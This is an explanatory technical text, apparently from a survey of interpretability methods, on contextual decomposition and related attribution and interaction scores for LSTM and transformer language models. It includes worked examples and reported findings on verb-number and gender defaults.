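More direct evidence comes from the same paper, in which an LSTM classified a sentence calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" as negative with 99.97% confidence. REAT attributed the largest share of that prediction to "terribly", and replacing the word with "extremely" or "very" made the prediction strongly positive.

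REAT can score every phrase from a single run of the network. But a phrase's score always equals the sum of its words' scores, as adding up the formula word by word confirms. Subtracting the words' scores from the phrase's score therefore gives zero, so REAT can't measure interactions. It also takes the gates' values as given.

### Splitting each state in two

CD, which Murdoch and colleagues introduced a year after cell decomposition, no longer takes the gates as given. For a chosen phrase, it writes each state as a sum:

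$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t .$$

The inside part $\beta$ is meant to hold what the phrase contributes on its own. The outside part $\gamma$ holds everything else, including whatever the phrase and other words produce together. All four parts start at zero, and at the end the logit splits the same way:

$$y_c = w_c^\top\beta_T + w_c^\top\gamma_T .$$

The first term is the phrase's score. Murdoch and colleagues suggest reading it like a coefficient in a logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability.

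To update the parts at each step, CD needs a rule for every operation in the LSTM. Weighted sums are easy to split. For example, the input to the forget gate is $W_f x_t + V_f\beta_{t-1} + V_f\gamma_{t-1} + b_f$. Here $V_f\beta_{t-1}$ belongs to the phrase, $V_f\gamma_{t-1}$ to the outside, and $W_f x_t$ to whichever contains the current word. CD keeps the bias separate for now. Let $p$ be the total from the phrase, $q$ the total from outside and $b$ the bias.

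### Turning a sigmoid or tanh into a sum

The gate's value is $\sigma(p+q+b)$, which does not split into separate functions of $p$, $q$ and $b$. Cell decomposition dealt with the same problem by adding terms in the order of the words, but these three have no natural order. CD therefore averages over orders, as the Shapley value does. Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they considered only orders that start with the bias, which leaves two:

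$$
\begin{aligned}
L(b) &= \sigma(b),\\
L(p) &= \tfrac12\big[\sigma(p+b)-\sigma(b)\big]+\tfrac12\big[\sigma(p+q+b)-\sigma(q+b)\big],\\
L(q) &= \tfrac12\big[\sigma(q+b)-\sigma(b)\big]+\tfrac12\big[\sigma(p+q+b)-\sigma(p+b)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The three contributions add up to the gate's exact value. Tanh units work the same way. Only a few terms enter each unit, so the average takes very little computation.

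A tanh is zero when its input is zero, but a sigmoid is 0.5, so the decomposition has to assign that 0.5 to some term. Murdoch and colleagues give the formula for tanh and state only that the sigmoid version is analogous. The equations above assign the 0.5 to the bias, so $L(b)$ is $\sigma(b)$ rather than $\sigma(b)-0.5$. Otherwise, the contributions would sum to 0.5 less than the gate's value.

The original formulation also keeps the current word and the earlier part of the phrase as separate terms in the average. Jin and colleagues give the compact form above, which combines them.

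### Sorting the products

Each gate is now a sum of three contributions, so its product with another sum expands into separate cross-terms. The forget gate has three parts and the old memory two, which gives six products. The input gate and the candidate have three parts each, which gives nine more. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, count the same 15 products and note that five of them go to the inside part. For the forget gate, CD assigns them like this:

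| Part of the forget gate | Times inside memory | Times outside memory |
|---|---|---|
| phrase | inside | outside |
| bias | inside | outside |
| outside | outside | outside |

And for the new content:

| Part of the input gate | Times phrase part of candidate | Times bias part of candidate | Times outside part of candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| phrase | inside | inside | outside |
| bias | inside | outside | outside |
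| outside | outside | outside | outside |

A product counts as part of the phrase's contribution if both factors come from the phrase, or if one comes from the phrase and the other from a bias. It counts as outside the phrase if any factor comes from outside, or if both factors are biases, because the network adds the product of the biases at every step regardless of the word.

With subscripts for the forget gate, input gate and candidate, the new memory is

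$$
\begin{aligned}
\beta^c_t &= \big[L(p_f)+L(b_f)\big]\odot\beta^c_{t-1} + L(p_i)\odot\big[L(p_g)+L(b_g)\big] + L(b_i)\odot L(p_g),\\
\gamma^c_t &= c_t-\beta^c_t .
\end{aligned}
$$

The same equations apply before, during and after the phrase. All that changes is whether the current word counts towards $p$ or $q$.

The last operation in the step is the product of the output gate and the tanh of the cell. CD splits the tanh by averaging over the two orders of $\beta^c_t$ and $\gamma^c_t$, and leaves the output gate whole:

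$$\beta_t = o_t\odot L(\beta^c_t), \qquad \gamma_t = o_t\odot L(\gamma^c_t).$$

Murdoch and colleagues tried splitting the output gate too and found no improvement.

### One step by hand

Take an LSTM with a single memory cell in the middle of a phrase. The memory so far is 0.7, of which 0.5 is inside and 0.2 outside. The first three columns of numbers are the inputs to each unit, and the rest are the contributions after averaging:

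| Unit | $p$ | $q$ | $b$ | $L(p)$ | $L(q)$ | $L(b)$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.231 | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| Input gate | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.421 | −0.190 | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| Candidate | 1 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.766 | −0.359 | 0.197 | 0.604 |

The actual cell state after the step is $0.500\times0.7+0.731\times0.604=0.792$. The inside part has three pieces:

- old memory kept by the forget gate's bias: $0.731\times0.5=0.366$
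- new content let in by the phrase's part of the input gate: $0.421\times(0.766+0.197)=0.406$
- new content let in by the input gate's bias: $0.500\times0.766=0.383$

They sum to 1.155 (the products use unrounded values), so the outside part is $0.792-1.155=-0.363$. The other words cancel about a third of what CD attributes to the phrase.

The tanh of the cell state is 0.659, which the averaging splits into 0.913 for the phrase and −0.254 for the rest. If the output gate is 0.5, the hidden state is 0.330, with 0.457 for the phrase and −0.127 for the rest. These two parts enter the gates at the next step.

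### The two-word example

In the two-word example, CD credits the forget gate's resting value of 0.5 to its bias, which is zero, and the remaining −0.381 to the gate word. It needs one run for each phrase:

- With the signal word as the phrase, the inside memory is 1 after the first step. At the second step the bias part of the gate keeps 0.5 of it inside, and the gate word's part sends −0.381 outside. The score is 0.5.
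- With the gate word as the phrase, the memory of 1 is outside. Every product that involves it stays outside, so the score is 0.
- With both words as the phrase, the memory and the whole gate are inside, and the score is 0.119.

The interaction is what the pair's score contains beyond the scores of its words, $0.119-0.5-0=-0.381$.

| Method | Signal word | Gate word | Pair | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
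| Cell difference | 1 | −0.881 | 0.119 | 0 |
| Cell decomposition, REAT | 0.119 | 0 | 0.119 | 0 |
| CD | 0.5 | 0 | 0.119 | −0.381 |

CD recovers the stand-alone contributions and the interaction from the first section. It also works under saturation. At $u=-20$, the three scores are 0.5, 0 and almost exactly 0, so the interaction is −0.5.

But the word scores alone would mislead a reader. The signal word scores 0.5 and the gate word scores 0, which hides the suppression, and the scores sum to 0.5 when the output is 0.119. Arras and colleagues list the network's output as the quantity that CD divides up. Within one run, the scores for a phrase and its outside part do sum to the output, but word scores from separate runs do not. Seeing what the gate word did requires computing a score for the two words together.

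### Scores for phrases and interactions

For any two phrases $A$ and $B$, the interaction score is

$$I(A,B)=\mathrm{CD}(A\cup B)-\mathrm{CD}(A)-\mathrm{CD}(B).$$

Murdoch and colleagues measured negation this way, with $A$ as the negation word and $B$ as the phrase it negates. Unlike with leave-one-out, neither part's score includes the gate's share of the interaction, so the subtraction gives the right sign.

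Murdoch and colleagues define a phrase as a run of neighbouring words, but the equations only ask whether the current word belongs to the chosen set. $A$ and $B$ can therefore be far apart. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, rely on this to measure how strongly pairs of words depend on each other in an LSTM that predicts the next word. They compare vectors instead of logits:

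$$\mathrm{DI}(A,B)=\frac{\lVert \beta_{A\cup B}-(\beta_A+\beta_B)\rVert}{\lVert \beta_{A\cup B}\rVert}.$$

Here $\beta_A$ is the inside part of the hidden state when $A$ is the phrase. The measure is a ratio of lengths, so it has no sign. In the two-word example it is $0.381/0.119=3.2$.

On English text, the measure was higher for pairs of words that are close in a sentence's grammatical structure than for pairs further apart in it, even when the number of words between them was the same. Since CD uses no information about grammar, this pattern suggests that the measure reflects something about how the LSTM combines words.

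Finding unknown interactions requires choosing which phrases to score. *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) automates this choice. Its algorithm scores every word, picks the highest-scoring ones, tries extending each by a neighbouring word, and ranks the extensions by how much the score rises. It continues until it has selected the whole sentence, producing a tree of phrases with a score at each node.

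They call the rise in score an interaction, but it also includes the added word's own contribution. In the two-word example, extending the signal word to the pair changes the score by −0.381, whereas extending the gate word changes it by +0.119. The algorithm looks for the largest rises, so it would rank the signal word's extension below the gate word's, even though the signal word's extension is the one that reveals the suppression.

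### The cost

According to Singh and colleagues, scoring one phrase takes about as much computation as one forward pass through the network. Scoring every word of a text of $T$ words takes $T$ passes of $T$ steps each, so the computation grows with the square of the length, as it does for leave-one-out. A 20-word sentence has 210 phrases of consecutive words, and a 160-word review has 12,880. REAT scores all of them in one pass but does not account for interactions.

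CD has an advantage over LRP when the network has many outputs, because LRP needs a separate backward pass for each class. Each CD pass produces the vector $\beta_T$, and multiplying it by the output weights gives the phrase's score for every class. The pass also produces $\beta_t$ at every earlier step. Jumelet and colleagues used CD on a language model, where each word in the vocabulary is a class and the network makes a new prediction after every word. Their LSTM had two layers, and they passed the inside and outside parts from the first layer to the second as well as forward in time.

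### Which steps are exact

The inside and outside parts add up to the true state at every step, because the averaging splits each unit's value exactly, the expansion of the products is ordinary algebra, and every cross-term goes to one part or the other. Saphra and Lopez measured the discrepancy at the logits in their own networks and found a relative error below $10^{-5}$, small enough to be rounding error. They also point out that this measurement does not cover a second kind of error, in how credit is divided between the phrase and its interactions. That error can be any size even when the sum is correct, because moving any amount from $\beta$ to $\gamma$ leaves the sum unchanged.

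CD's choice to average over orders lets the surrounding words influence the phrase's score. Jin and colleagues point out that the formula for $L(p)$ contains $q$, so the inside part changes with the context even though it is supposed to hold the phrase's own contribution. In the step worked by hand, CD attributes 1.155 to the phrase. With the outside inputs and the outside memory set to zero, and after subtracting what the biases alone would add, the phrase would add 1.001 to the cell. CD's figure is higher because the outside words moved the candidate from the flat part of the tanh to a steeper part, where the phrase's input has more effect.

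Averaging also hides interactions that don't involve a gate. In the earlier example, two words each add 3 to a cell coordinate. Either one alone nearly saturates the tanh, so their true interaction is −0.99. CD gives each word 0.5 and the pair 1, so subtracting the words' scores from the pair's gives an interaction of zero. The averaging has divided the interaction equally between the two words, as a Shapley value would. CD keeps an interaction separate when it comes from the input or forget gate, but divides it among the terms when it comes from a sigmoid or tanh applied to a sum.

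CD also leaves the output gate whole, a choice that has a similar effect. If the second word in the two-word example shut the output gate instead of the forget gate, the output would still be 0.119. But CD would give 0.119 to the signal word, 0 to the gate word and 0.119 to the pair, as cell decomposition does, so the measured interaction would be 0. CD's ability to detect suppression therefore depends on which gate produces it.

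The treatment of the bias matters most for phrases far from the end of a text. After the phrase ends, its inside memory is multiplied at each step by only the part of the forget gate that comes from the bias and the phrase itself. Suppose the forget gate has a bias of 1, which alone gives it a value of 0.73, and later words raise it to 0.99. After ten more words, the network has kept 90% of the phrase's content, but if the phrase has no influence on the gate, the inside part has kept only 4%. The other 86% is counted in the outside part, as an interaction with the words that kept the gate open.

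Jumelet and colleagues dispute the practice of putting the bias first, and they also change which cross-terms go inside. That choice determines which word gets credit at a gate. In the two-word example, the −0.381 is the product of the gate word's contribution to the gate and the signal word's contribution to the memory. CD places it outside in both single-word runs because the other word counts as outside in each run. A different choice of cross-terms could assign it to either word.

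## Who owns an interaction

Contextual decomposition (CD) can measure the interaction in the two-word example because it leaves the −0.381 out of both words' scores. To be complete, an explanation with one score per word must assign that amount to the words, but the LSTM's equations don't determine how.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, show how general this choice is. They prove that fourteen methods, including gradient times input, integrated gradients, leave-one-out and the Shapley value, all compute a score of the form

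$$a_i = \sum_j w_{i,j}\,\psi(j) + \sum_S w_{i,S}\,J(S),$$

where $\psi(j)$ is the effect of input $j$ alone and $J(S)$ is the interaction of the group $S$. The methods differ mainly in their weights $w$. Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a fair division. An input should get the whole of its own effect, only the members of $S$ should get any of $J(S)$, and their shares should add up to $J(S)$.

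CD is not one of the fourteen methods, but the same terms describe it. In the two-word example, the signal word has an effect of 0.5 alone and the gate word has none, so the possible divisions differ only in what happens to the interaction:

| Who gets the −0.381 | Signal word | Gate word |
|---|---|---|
| neither word (original CD) | 0.5 | 0 |
| both words in full (leave-one-out) | 0.119 | −0.381 |
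| half each (Shapley value) | 0.310 | −0.190 |
| the gate word | 0.5 | −0.381 |
| the signal word | 0.119 | 0 |

The first two rows violate the third principle, while the other three satisfy all the principles. Fairness in this sense rules out dropping an interaction or counting it twice, but any reason to favour one word over the other has to come from the purpose of the scores.

### Generalised contextual decomposition

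Jumelet and colleagues argue for attributing the interaction to the signal. They object that original CD discards information whose release depends on later words. In "The boys near the car greet", the form of the verb depends only on "boys", but the words in between determine when the verb is due and the network needs that information. If those words open a gate that lets the information through, original CD does not attribute it to the subject.

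Their method, generalised contextual decomposition (GCD), lets the user choose which cross-terms count as inside. For their main analysis they add three terms to the inside part of the cell. With $p$ for the phrase's input to a unit, $q$ for the input from other words and $b$ for the bias, these are

$$L(q_f)\odot\beta^c_{t-1} \;+\; L(q_i)\odot L(p_g) \;+\; \big[\,L(b_i)\odot L(b_g)\ \text{if word } t \text{ is in the phrase}\,\big].$$

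The first two terms are the phrase's own signal passing through gates that other words helped to set. The reverse terms, $L(p_f)\odot\gamma^c_{t-1}$ and $L(p_i)\odot L(q_g)$, are excluded, so a phrase gets no credit for gating other words' signals. The third term, which comes from Singh and colleagues, assigns the product of two biases to the word the network is processing.

This fixes the problem with phrases far from the end of a text. In the earlier example, the network kept 90% of the phrase's content after ten more words. GCD attributes all 90% to the phrase, while original CD attributed only 4%.

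On the two-word example, GCD scores the signal word at $0.5 - 0.381 = 0.119$, because the gate word's effect on the signal word's memory now counts toward the signal word. The gate word scores 0, because the memory it acts on belongs to the signal word. Signal-take-all LRP gives the same scores, and Jumelet and colleagues acknowledge taking the idea from Arras and colleagues. The pair also scores 0.119, so subtracting the words' scores from the pair's gives an interaction of zero. GCD can't measure the interaction because it has already included it in the signal word's score.

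Whether that matters depends on the question. It makes sense to follow a noun's content through the gates when asking which noun determined the form of a verb. But when a positive word fails to make a review positive, the gate is the explanation, and GCD gives it no score. In the game described earlier, GCD also gives the moneybag no credit for making later coins count.

### Singular verbs and "he" as defaults

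Jumelet and colleagues applied GCD to an existing language model with two LSTM layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia text. They began each sentence from the state the network reaches after a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker, which worked better than starting from zeros. Then they checked whether parts of the logits were enough to rank the correct verb form above the wrong one.

One part was the subject's inside part. Another was the same part without any product that involves a gate or candidate bias. The third contained what the biases contribute when every word counts as outside, although the words can still gate that contribution. The percentages of sentences with the correct verb ranked higher were:

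| Sentence type | Whole network | Subject | Biases | Subject without bias products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject, verb next | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| Plural subject, verb next | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| Singular subject, plural noun between | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural subject, singular noun between | 92.0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The biases strongly favour singular verbs whatever the subject is. A plural subject alone is enough to produce a plural verb, and isolating it removes the errors caused by a noun between the subject and the verb. But in the simplest singular sentences, isolating the subject makes the predictions worse. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the singular is a default, partly stored in the biases, and that the network predicts a plural only when the subject gives evidence for one.

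They call the link between plural subjects and verbs causal, but the experiment doesn't establish this because nobody changed the network or its input. The percentages come from one part of a logit, so they depend on the rules that define that part. The whole network's accuracy gives mixed support for a singular default. When a name follows the subject, as in "The boys near Pat", accuracy is 68.9% for plural subjects and 99.3% for singular ones. But when a noun of the opposite number comes between subject and verb, the network is more accurate with plural subjects than with singular ones.

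The second experiment used sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because", where the next word could be "he" or "she". The network scored "he" above "she" in 100% of sentences with two male nouns and 1.2% of those with two female nouns. The part of the score due to the biases was higher for "he" in every sentence. This is partly because the output layer's bias is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", but the part due to the other biases was still higher for "he" in at least 92% of sentences.

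When Jumelet and colleagues replaced the nouns with occupations, the default showed in the network's behaviour. The network preferred "he" in 84.6% of sentences even when both occupations were stereotyped as female, such as nurse and housekeeper. Female stereotypes were usually not enough to make it prefer "she", although male stereotypes did count as evidence for "he".

Word frequency doesn't explain both defaults. "He" was nearly four times as common as "she" in the training text, but the plural verbs used in the tests were more than five times as common as the singular ones.

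### Where the bias goes

These results also depend on the order of the terms when a sigmoid or tanh is split into contributions. The original CD puts the bias first, whereas Jumelet and colleagues average over all orders. They argue that putting the bias first gives it too much credit, since its contribution then doesn't depend on the size of the other terms.

Suppose a tanh unit's only inputs are 2 from its bias and 2 from the phrase, so its value is 0.999. If the bias is added first, it is credited with 0.964 and the phrase with the remaining 0.035. Averaging over both orders credits each with 0.500, which makes the phrase's contribution fourteen times larger even though the network's computation is the same.

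Putting the bias first measures how the words change a unit that would otherwise be at rest, just as other methods measure changes from a baseline. This suits questions about the words. Averaging over all orders treats the bias as one more input and measures its share of the unit's value, which suits questions about how much the network relies on its biases.

Jumelet and colleagues discovered how much this mattered only after reviewers had read the paper, and they published both sets of results:

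| Sentence type | Subject, bias first | Subject, all orders | Without bias products, bias first | Without bias products, all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject, verb next | 100 | 73.3 | 7.7 | 69.7 |
| Plural subject, verb next | 100 | 100 | 65.7 | 100 |
| Singular subject, plural noun between | 91.7 | 90.3 | 14.3 | 60.5 |
| Plural subject, singular noun between | 100 | 100 | 82.7 | 100 |

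For the same network and the same simple singular sentences, accuracy without bias products is 7.7% with the bias first and 69.7% with all orders averaged. Guessing would give 50%. The first figure suggests that a singular subject points to the wrong verb, while the second suggests that it usually points to the right one.

The output layer's bias may be part of the reason. It is higher on average for the plural verbs, and both figures include it. Putting the gate and candidate biases first shrinks the subject's contribution, so the output bias can more easily outweigh it. With all orders averaged and the output bias removed, accuracy rises from 69.7% to 86.3%.

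Singular sentences depend more on the biases than plural ones do, whether the bias comes first or all orders are averaged, but the absolute size of a contribution changes between the two versions. Even the claim that a singular subject is insufficient in the simplest sentences holds only when all orders are averaged, because a singular subject gives 100% when the bias comes first. A conclusion drawn from CD is therefore safer if it compares two conditions under the same rules and still holds under the other treatment of the bias.

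Kersten, Wong and colleagues (2021) add a reason for caution in *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*. They applied GCD to language models they had trained on English and Dutch, including two-layer LSTMs of the same size, and measured how often the subject's score was higher for the correct verb form than for the wrong one. In simple English sentences, this happened for 93.3% of singular subjects but only 35.7% of plural ones, although the LSTM predicted the correct verb for 92.7% and 96.3% respectively. For the Dutch LSTM, the score was higher for the correct form with 65.4% of singular subjects and 58.6% of plural ones, a much smaller difference.

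The mismatch is even clearer in one English construction, a "that" clause with a singular subject and a plural noun before the verb. The LSTM chose the correct singular verb in only 43.7% of these sentences, but the subject's score favoured it in 94.0%. Other words may have outweighed the subject, so the scores could still be right. But a bias towards the singular in GCD scores does not by itself show that a network predicts the singular by default. Kersten and colleagues do not settle what causes the bias.

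### Trees of phrases

A method can report the interaction separately instead of assigning it to a word. Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), the tree-building algorithm from Singh and colleagues, displays interactions as changes in score as phrases grow. In their illustration, adding "very" to "good" makes the score more positive, and adding "not" to "very good" makes it negative.

They also used a tree to diagnose an error. An LSTM had classified a negative sentence as positive, although it scored both main phrases correctly, one praising the cast and the other criticising the film. The score became wrong only when the two phrases were joined, which word scores would not have shown.

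The algorithm ranks possible extensions by how much each raises the score, which mixes the interaction with the added word's own effect. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, define an interaction as the difference between the combined group's score and the scores of the original groups. Subtracting both words' scores would give −0.381 in the two-word example, whichever word the algorithm started from. But as they describe it, the algorithm still subtracts only the score of the phrase being extended.

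Singh and colleagues tested ACD on eleven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The students saw explanations from two networks and had to say which network was more accurate overall. For film reviews, the weaker network was a copy of the LSTM with a quarter of its weights shuffled, which lowered its accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. Each question included one sentence that only the original network got right and one that only the weaker copy got right, so the students couldn't choose by counting errors.

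On film reviews, only ACD and plain CD helped students do better than guessing. ACD's lead over integrated gradients and leave-one-out was statistically significant, but its lead over CD was not. The advantage may therefore come from CD's scores and not from the tree. Each method had only 33 answers for film reviews, three from each student.

The students then ranked the explanations by how much they increased trust in the network, and ACD came first by a significant margin. This ranking measures plausibility. The first task is better evidence of faithfulness, because explanations unrelated to the networks could not have helped students tell the networks apart.

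### Averaging over contexts

Jin and colleagues object that any interaction computed from CD scores is unreliable, because those scores still depend on the surrounding words. Their own method, sampling and occlusion, averages a phrase's leave-one-out score over $K$ sampled contexts:

$$\phi(A)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[F(A,\hat x_k)-F(\text{blank},\hat x_k)\Big],$$

where $\hat x_k$ is the sentence with the $k$-th set of replacements around the phrase $A$. They used 20 samples and replaced 10 neighbouring words. In a long text the remaining words stay as they were, so the score is independent only of the nearby context.

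They also repaired CD itself. Sampling and contextual decomposition records the input to every activation function in the sampled contexts and defines the phrase's contribution as

$$\beta' = \mathbb E_\gamma\big[\sigma(\beta+\gamma)-\sigma(\gamma)\big].$$

In the LSTM's products, where $\beta_1,\gamma_1$ and $\beta_2,\gamma_2$ are the parts of the two factors, the inside part is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\beta_1+\gamma_1)(\beta_2+\gamma_2)-\gamma_1\gamma_2\big].$$

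Expanding this expression shows that both cross-terms, $\beta_1\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_1\beta_2$, now count as inside. But the outside parts are averages over sampled contexts, so a phrase gets credit for its interaction with a typical sentence rather than the one it appeared in.

In the two-word example, the gate word contributes −0.381 to the gate, and its score is this contribution multiplied by the average signal in the sampled contexts. If the average is zero, the gate word scores 0. If the words that usually come before it carry an average signal of 0.4, it scores −0.152. A word that regularly suppresses positive content could therefore get a negative score of its own, which is impossible under both original CD and GCD in this example.

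Jin and colleagues also included CD and ACD in their comparison with people's sentiment ratings, and tested BERT as well as the LSTM. The correlations were:

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| ACD | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Phrase fed to the network alone | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Sampling and CD | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.56 | 0.66 |

ACD's low score for the LSTM again shows how much small rules matter. Singh and colleagues had adapted CD for deep image networks. Their version applies an activation function to the inside part alone. It divides each bias between the inside and outside parts in proportion to their sizes, which is a third way of treating the bias. Jin and colleagues point out that this division also makes the scores depend on context.

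Sampling clearly beats feeding the phrase to the network alone only with BERT.

### Interdependence in LSTMs

Saphra and Lopez's interdependence measure relies on original CD leaving interactions unassigned. In the two-word example, the measure is 3.2 under original CD but would be zero with GCD's cross-terms.

The measure divides by the length of the pair's inside part, which can exaggerate interactions that nearly cancel the signal. If the gate word's input were −20, the interaction would change only from −0.381 to −0.5, but the measure would rise from 3.2 to more than 200 million because the inside part would be almost zero. The measure works better for comparing pairs whose combined contributions are similar in size.

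Saphra and Lopez used it to study how an LSTM learns that "either" predicts a later "or". They generated a corpus of a million random symbols from a vocabulary of a thousand. In 1,000 places they inserted an opening symbol, a span of fixed length and a closing symbol. The spans were random in one version, while in the other they came from a list of 100 sequences that also appeared often elsewhere in the corpus, so the network could learn them separately.

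Networks trained with familiar spans learned to predict the closing symbol sooner, but failed when tested on new random spans. They seem, from their output alone, never to have learned that the opening symbol predicts the closing one. But when the phrase was only the opening symbol, CD's inside part did predict the closing symbol, and did so earlier in training than in the network trained on random spans.

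The interdependence between the opening symbol and the span was much higher for familiar spans and rose throughout training. Saphra and Lopez conclude that the network had built the long-distance rule from spans it had already learned, so the rule failed without them. The interaction score is useful here because the output and the opening symbol's score seem to contradict each other, and the interaction explains why. However, this explanation depends on CD dividing credit correctly between the symbol and its interactions, which their error measurement does not test.

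### Interaction scores for any network

CD's interaction scores need rules for each operation in the network. More general scores start from the function $F$. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply integrated gradients twice. The first application gives a score for input $i$, and the second measures how much input $j$ contributed to that score. For $i \ne j$ the result is

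$$\Gamma_{i,j} = (x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2F\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta .$$

The method is called integrated Hessians, after the matrix of second derivatives. Input $i$'s main effect, $\Gamma_{i,i}$, is its score minus its interactions. All the entries add up to the change from the baseline. Networks built from piecewise linear units have second derivatives of zero, so Janizek and colleagues replace those units with smooth approximations. An LSTM's sigmoid and tanh units need no replacement.

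The Integrated Hessians paper illustrates the method's advantage over integrated gradients with a network that gives a high output only when exactly one of two inputs is on. The output is zero whether both inputs are on or both are off, and integrated gradients gives the same scores both times. Integrated Hessians finds a strong negative interaction when both are on. A second derivative taken only at that point would miss the interaction because the network is saturated there.

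In the two-word example, the main effects are 0.384 for the signal word and −0.063 for the gate word, and the two interaction entries sum to −0.202. The total is the correct 0.119, but about half of the true interaction of −0.381 is counted in the main effects. The gate word gets a main effect although it produces nothing alone. With an input of −20, that effect becomes positive, at 0.047, even though the word only erases.

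Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) call this leakage in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*. In their example, $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$, the input $x_2$ has no effect without $x_1$. Integrated Hessians still gives $x_2$ four ninths of the interaction as its own effect, because the path varies both inputs together.

Shapley interaction scores avoid the leakage by comparing outputs with inputs present or absent. Sarpong and Commey describe them as the discrete counterpart of integrated Hessians. For pairs, the Shapley–Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues is

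$$\psi_{ij}=\sum_{S\not\ni i,j}\frac{2}{T\binom{T-1}{|S|}}\Big[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\Big],$$

where $v(S)$ is again the output with only the words in $S$ in place. A single word's score is its effect alone, and the index divides an interaction among three or more words equally over the pairs they form. The two-word example gives 0.5, 0 and −0.381, the same as original CD. Unlike CD, the index gives this result whichever gate the second word controls.

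The amount of computation is again the obstacle. A 160-word review has 12,720 pairs of words, and the sum for each pair runs over all subsets of the other words. Janizek and colleagues estimated that even a sampled version of a related index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples with 500 features each. *SPEX* (2025) extends interaction scores to long inputs for large language models by using the observation that few possible interactions are large. It reports that an earlier general framework could handle only about 20 inputs.

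A simpler score averages the same difference in square brackets over a sample of contexts. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) uses this score to measure how information from an earlier phase of a task combines with information from a later one in systems that turn images and instructions into actions. In the paper's interpretation, a positive value suggests that the two complement each other, and a negative value suggests redundancy or suppression.

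That ambiguity is serious for a gated network. Two words that each nearly saturate a tanh have an interaction of −0.99 because either word alone would have been enough, whereas the interaction in the two-word example is negative because one word erases the other. We can distinguish the cases by the effect of each word alone, since both effects are close to 1 in the first case but are 0.5 and 0 in the second. An interaction score is therefore hard to interpret unless those effects are reported with it.

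The scores so far are symmetric, so they don't indicate which word acted on which. Baniecki and colleagues address this by measuring how much one input changes another input's attribution score. With two words, the effect of $j$ on $i$ is simply the score of $i$ with both in place, minus its score when $j$ is blank. With more words, it is the Shapley value of $j$ in a game whose payoff is the score of $i$. This works with any attribution method that can score an input with some words blanked. In the two-word example, it divides each method's scores as follows:

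| Method | Signal word alone | Change due to gate word | Gate word alone | Change due to signal word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.5 | −0.190 | 0 | −0.190 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | −0.217 | 0 | −0.164 |
| Signal-take-all LRP | 0.5 | −0.381 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the most useful for gates. Signal-take-all gives the gate word a score of zero, but the signal word's score falls from 0.5 to 0.119 when the gate word is present. The LRP scores therefore reflect the suppression, but only a second run with the gate word blanked reveals it. The row also correctly shows that the gate word acts on the signal, not the reverse.

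Baniecki and colleagues tried the approach with a version of LRP for transformers on Gemma 3, an open language model from Google. It picked out the pair "honey" and "butter" in one prompt about a vegan recipe. They describe these language results as a qualitative demonstration on a few prompts and note that a proper comparison would need to test faithfulness. The method also has the problem of unnatural inputs, because every score it compares comes from a partly blanked sentence.

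## Separating positive from negative evidence in sentiment analysis

Murdoch and colleagues used CD, gradient times input, leave-one-out, integrated gradients and cell decomposition to score a Yelp review containing the phrase "used to be my favorite", a negative remark built around a positive word. CD gave "favorite" a positive score, while the other four methods scored it as negative or neutral. CD also scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The researchers report a similar pattern for "not worth the time".

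"Favorite" was labeled positive because its coefficient in a different model, a logistic regression, was in the 93rd percentile. That coefficient is the same in every review, whatever the surrounding words. Most of the disagreement about these experiments is over whether such a fixed coefficient is the right standard for an LSTM.

### The networks and the data

Murdoch and colleagues trained an LSTM on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film reviews of 2 to 52 words in which people rated individual phrases as well as whole reviews. It classified 87.2% of reviews correctly as positive or negative, compared with 83.2% for a bag-of-words logistic regression, which gives each word one weight and ignores word order.

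A second LSTM, trained on 560,000 Yelp reviews, had an accuracy of 95.4%, compared with 94.3% for a logistic regression on short sequences of words. The explanations cover only a random subset of Yelp texts of at most 40 words, so they don't include reviews of typical length.

Leave-one-out and CD can score a phrase directly. For the other three methods, Murdoch and colleagues added up the scores of the phrase's words.

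### Phrases that disagree with their surroundings

To find more cases like "favorite", they searched the Yelp data for phrases of up to five words that contained a shorter phrase of the opposite sentiment. Both the full phrase and the inner phrase needed an absolute score above 1.5 in the logistic regression. CD gave clearly different scores to positive and negative inner phrases, while the other methods gave the two groups nearly identical score distributions. They reported these results only as plots, without summary statistics.

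For the treebank experiment on longer phrases, Murdoch and colleagues looked for phrases that made up one third to two thirds of a review and had the opposite label to the whole review. In one example, a reviewer finds it "easy to love" an actress but "harder and harder to understand her choices". Only CD scored the first part as positive.

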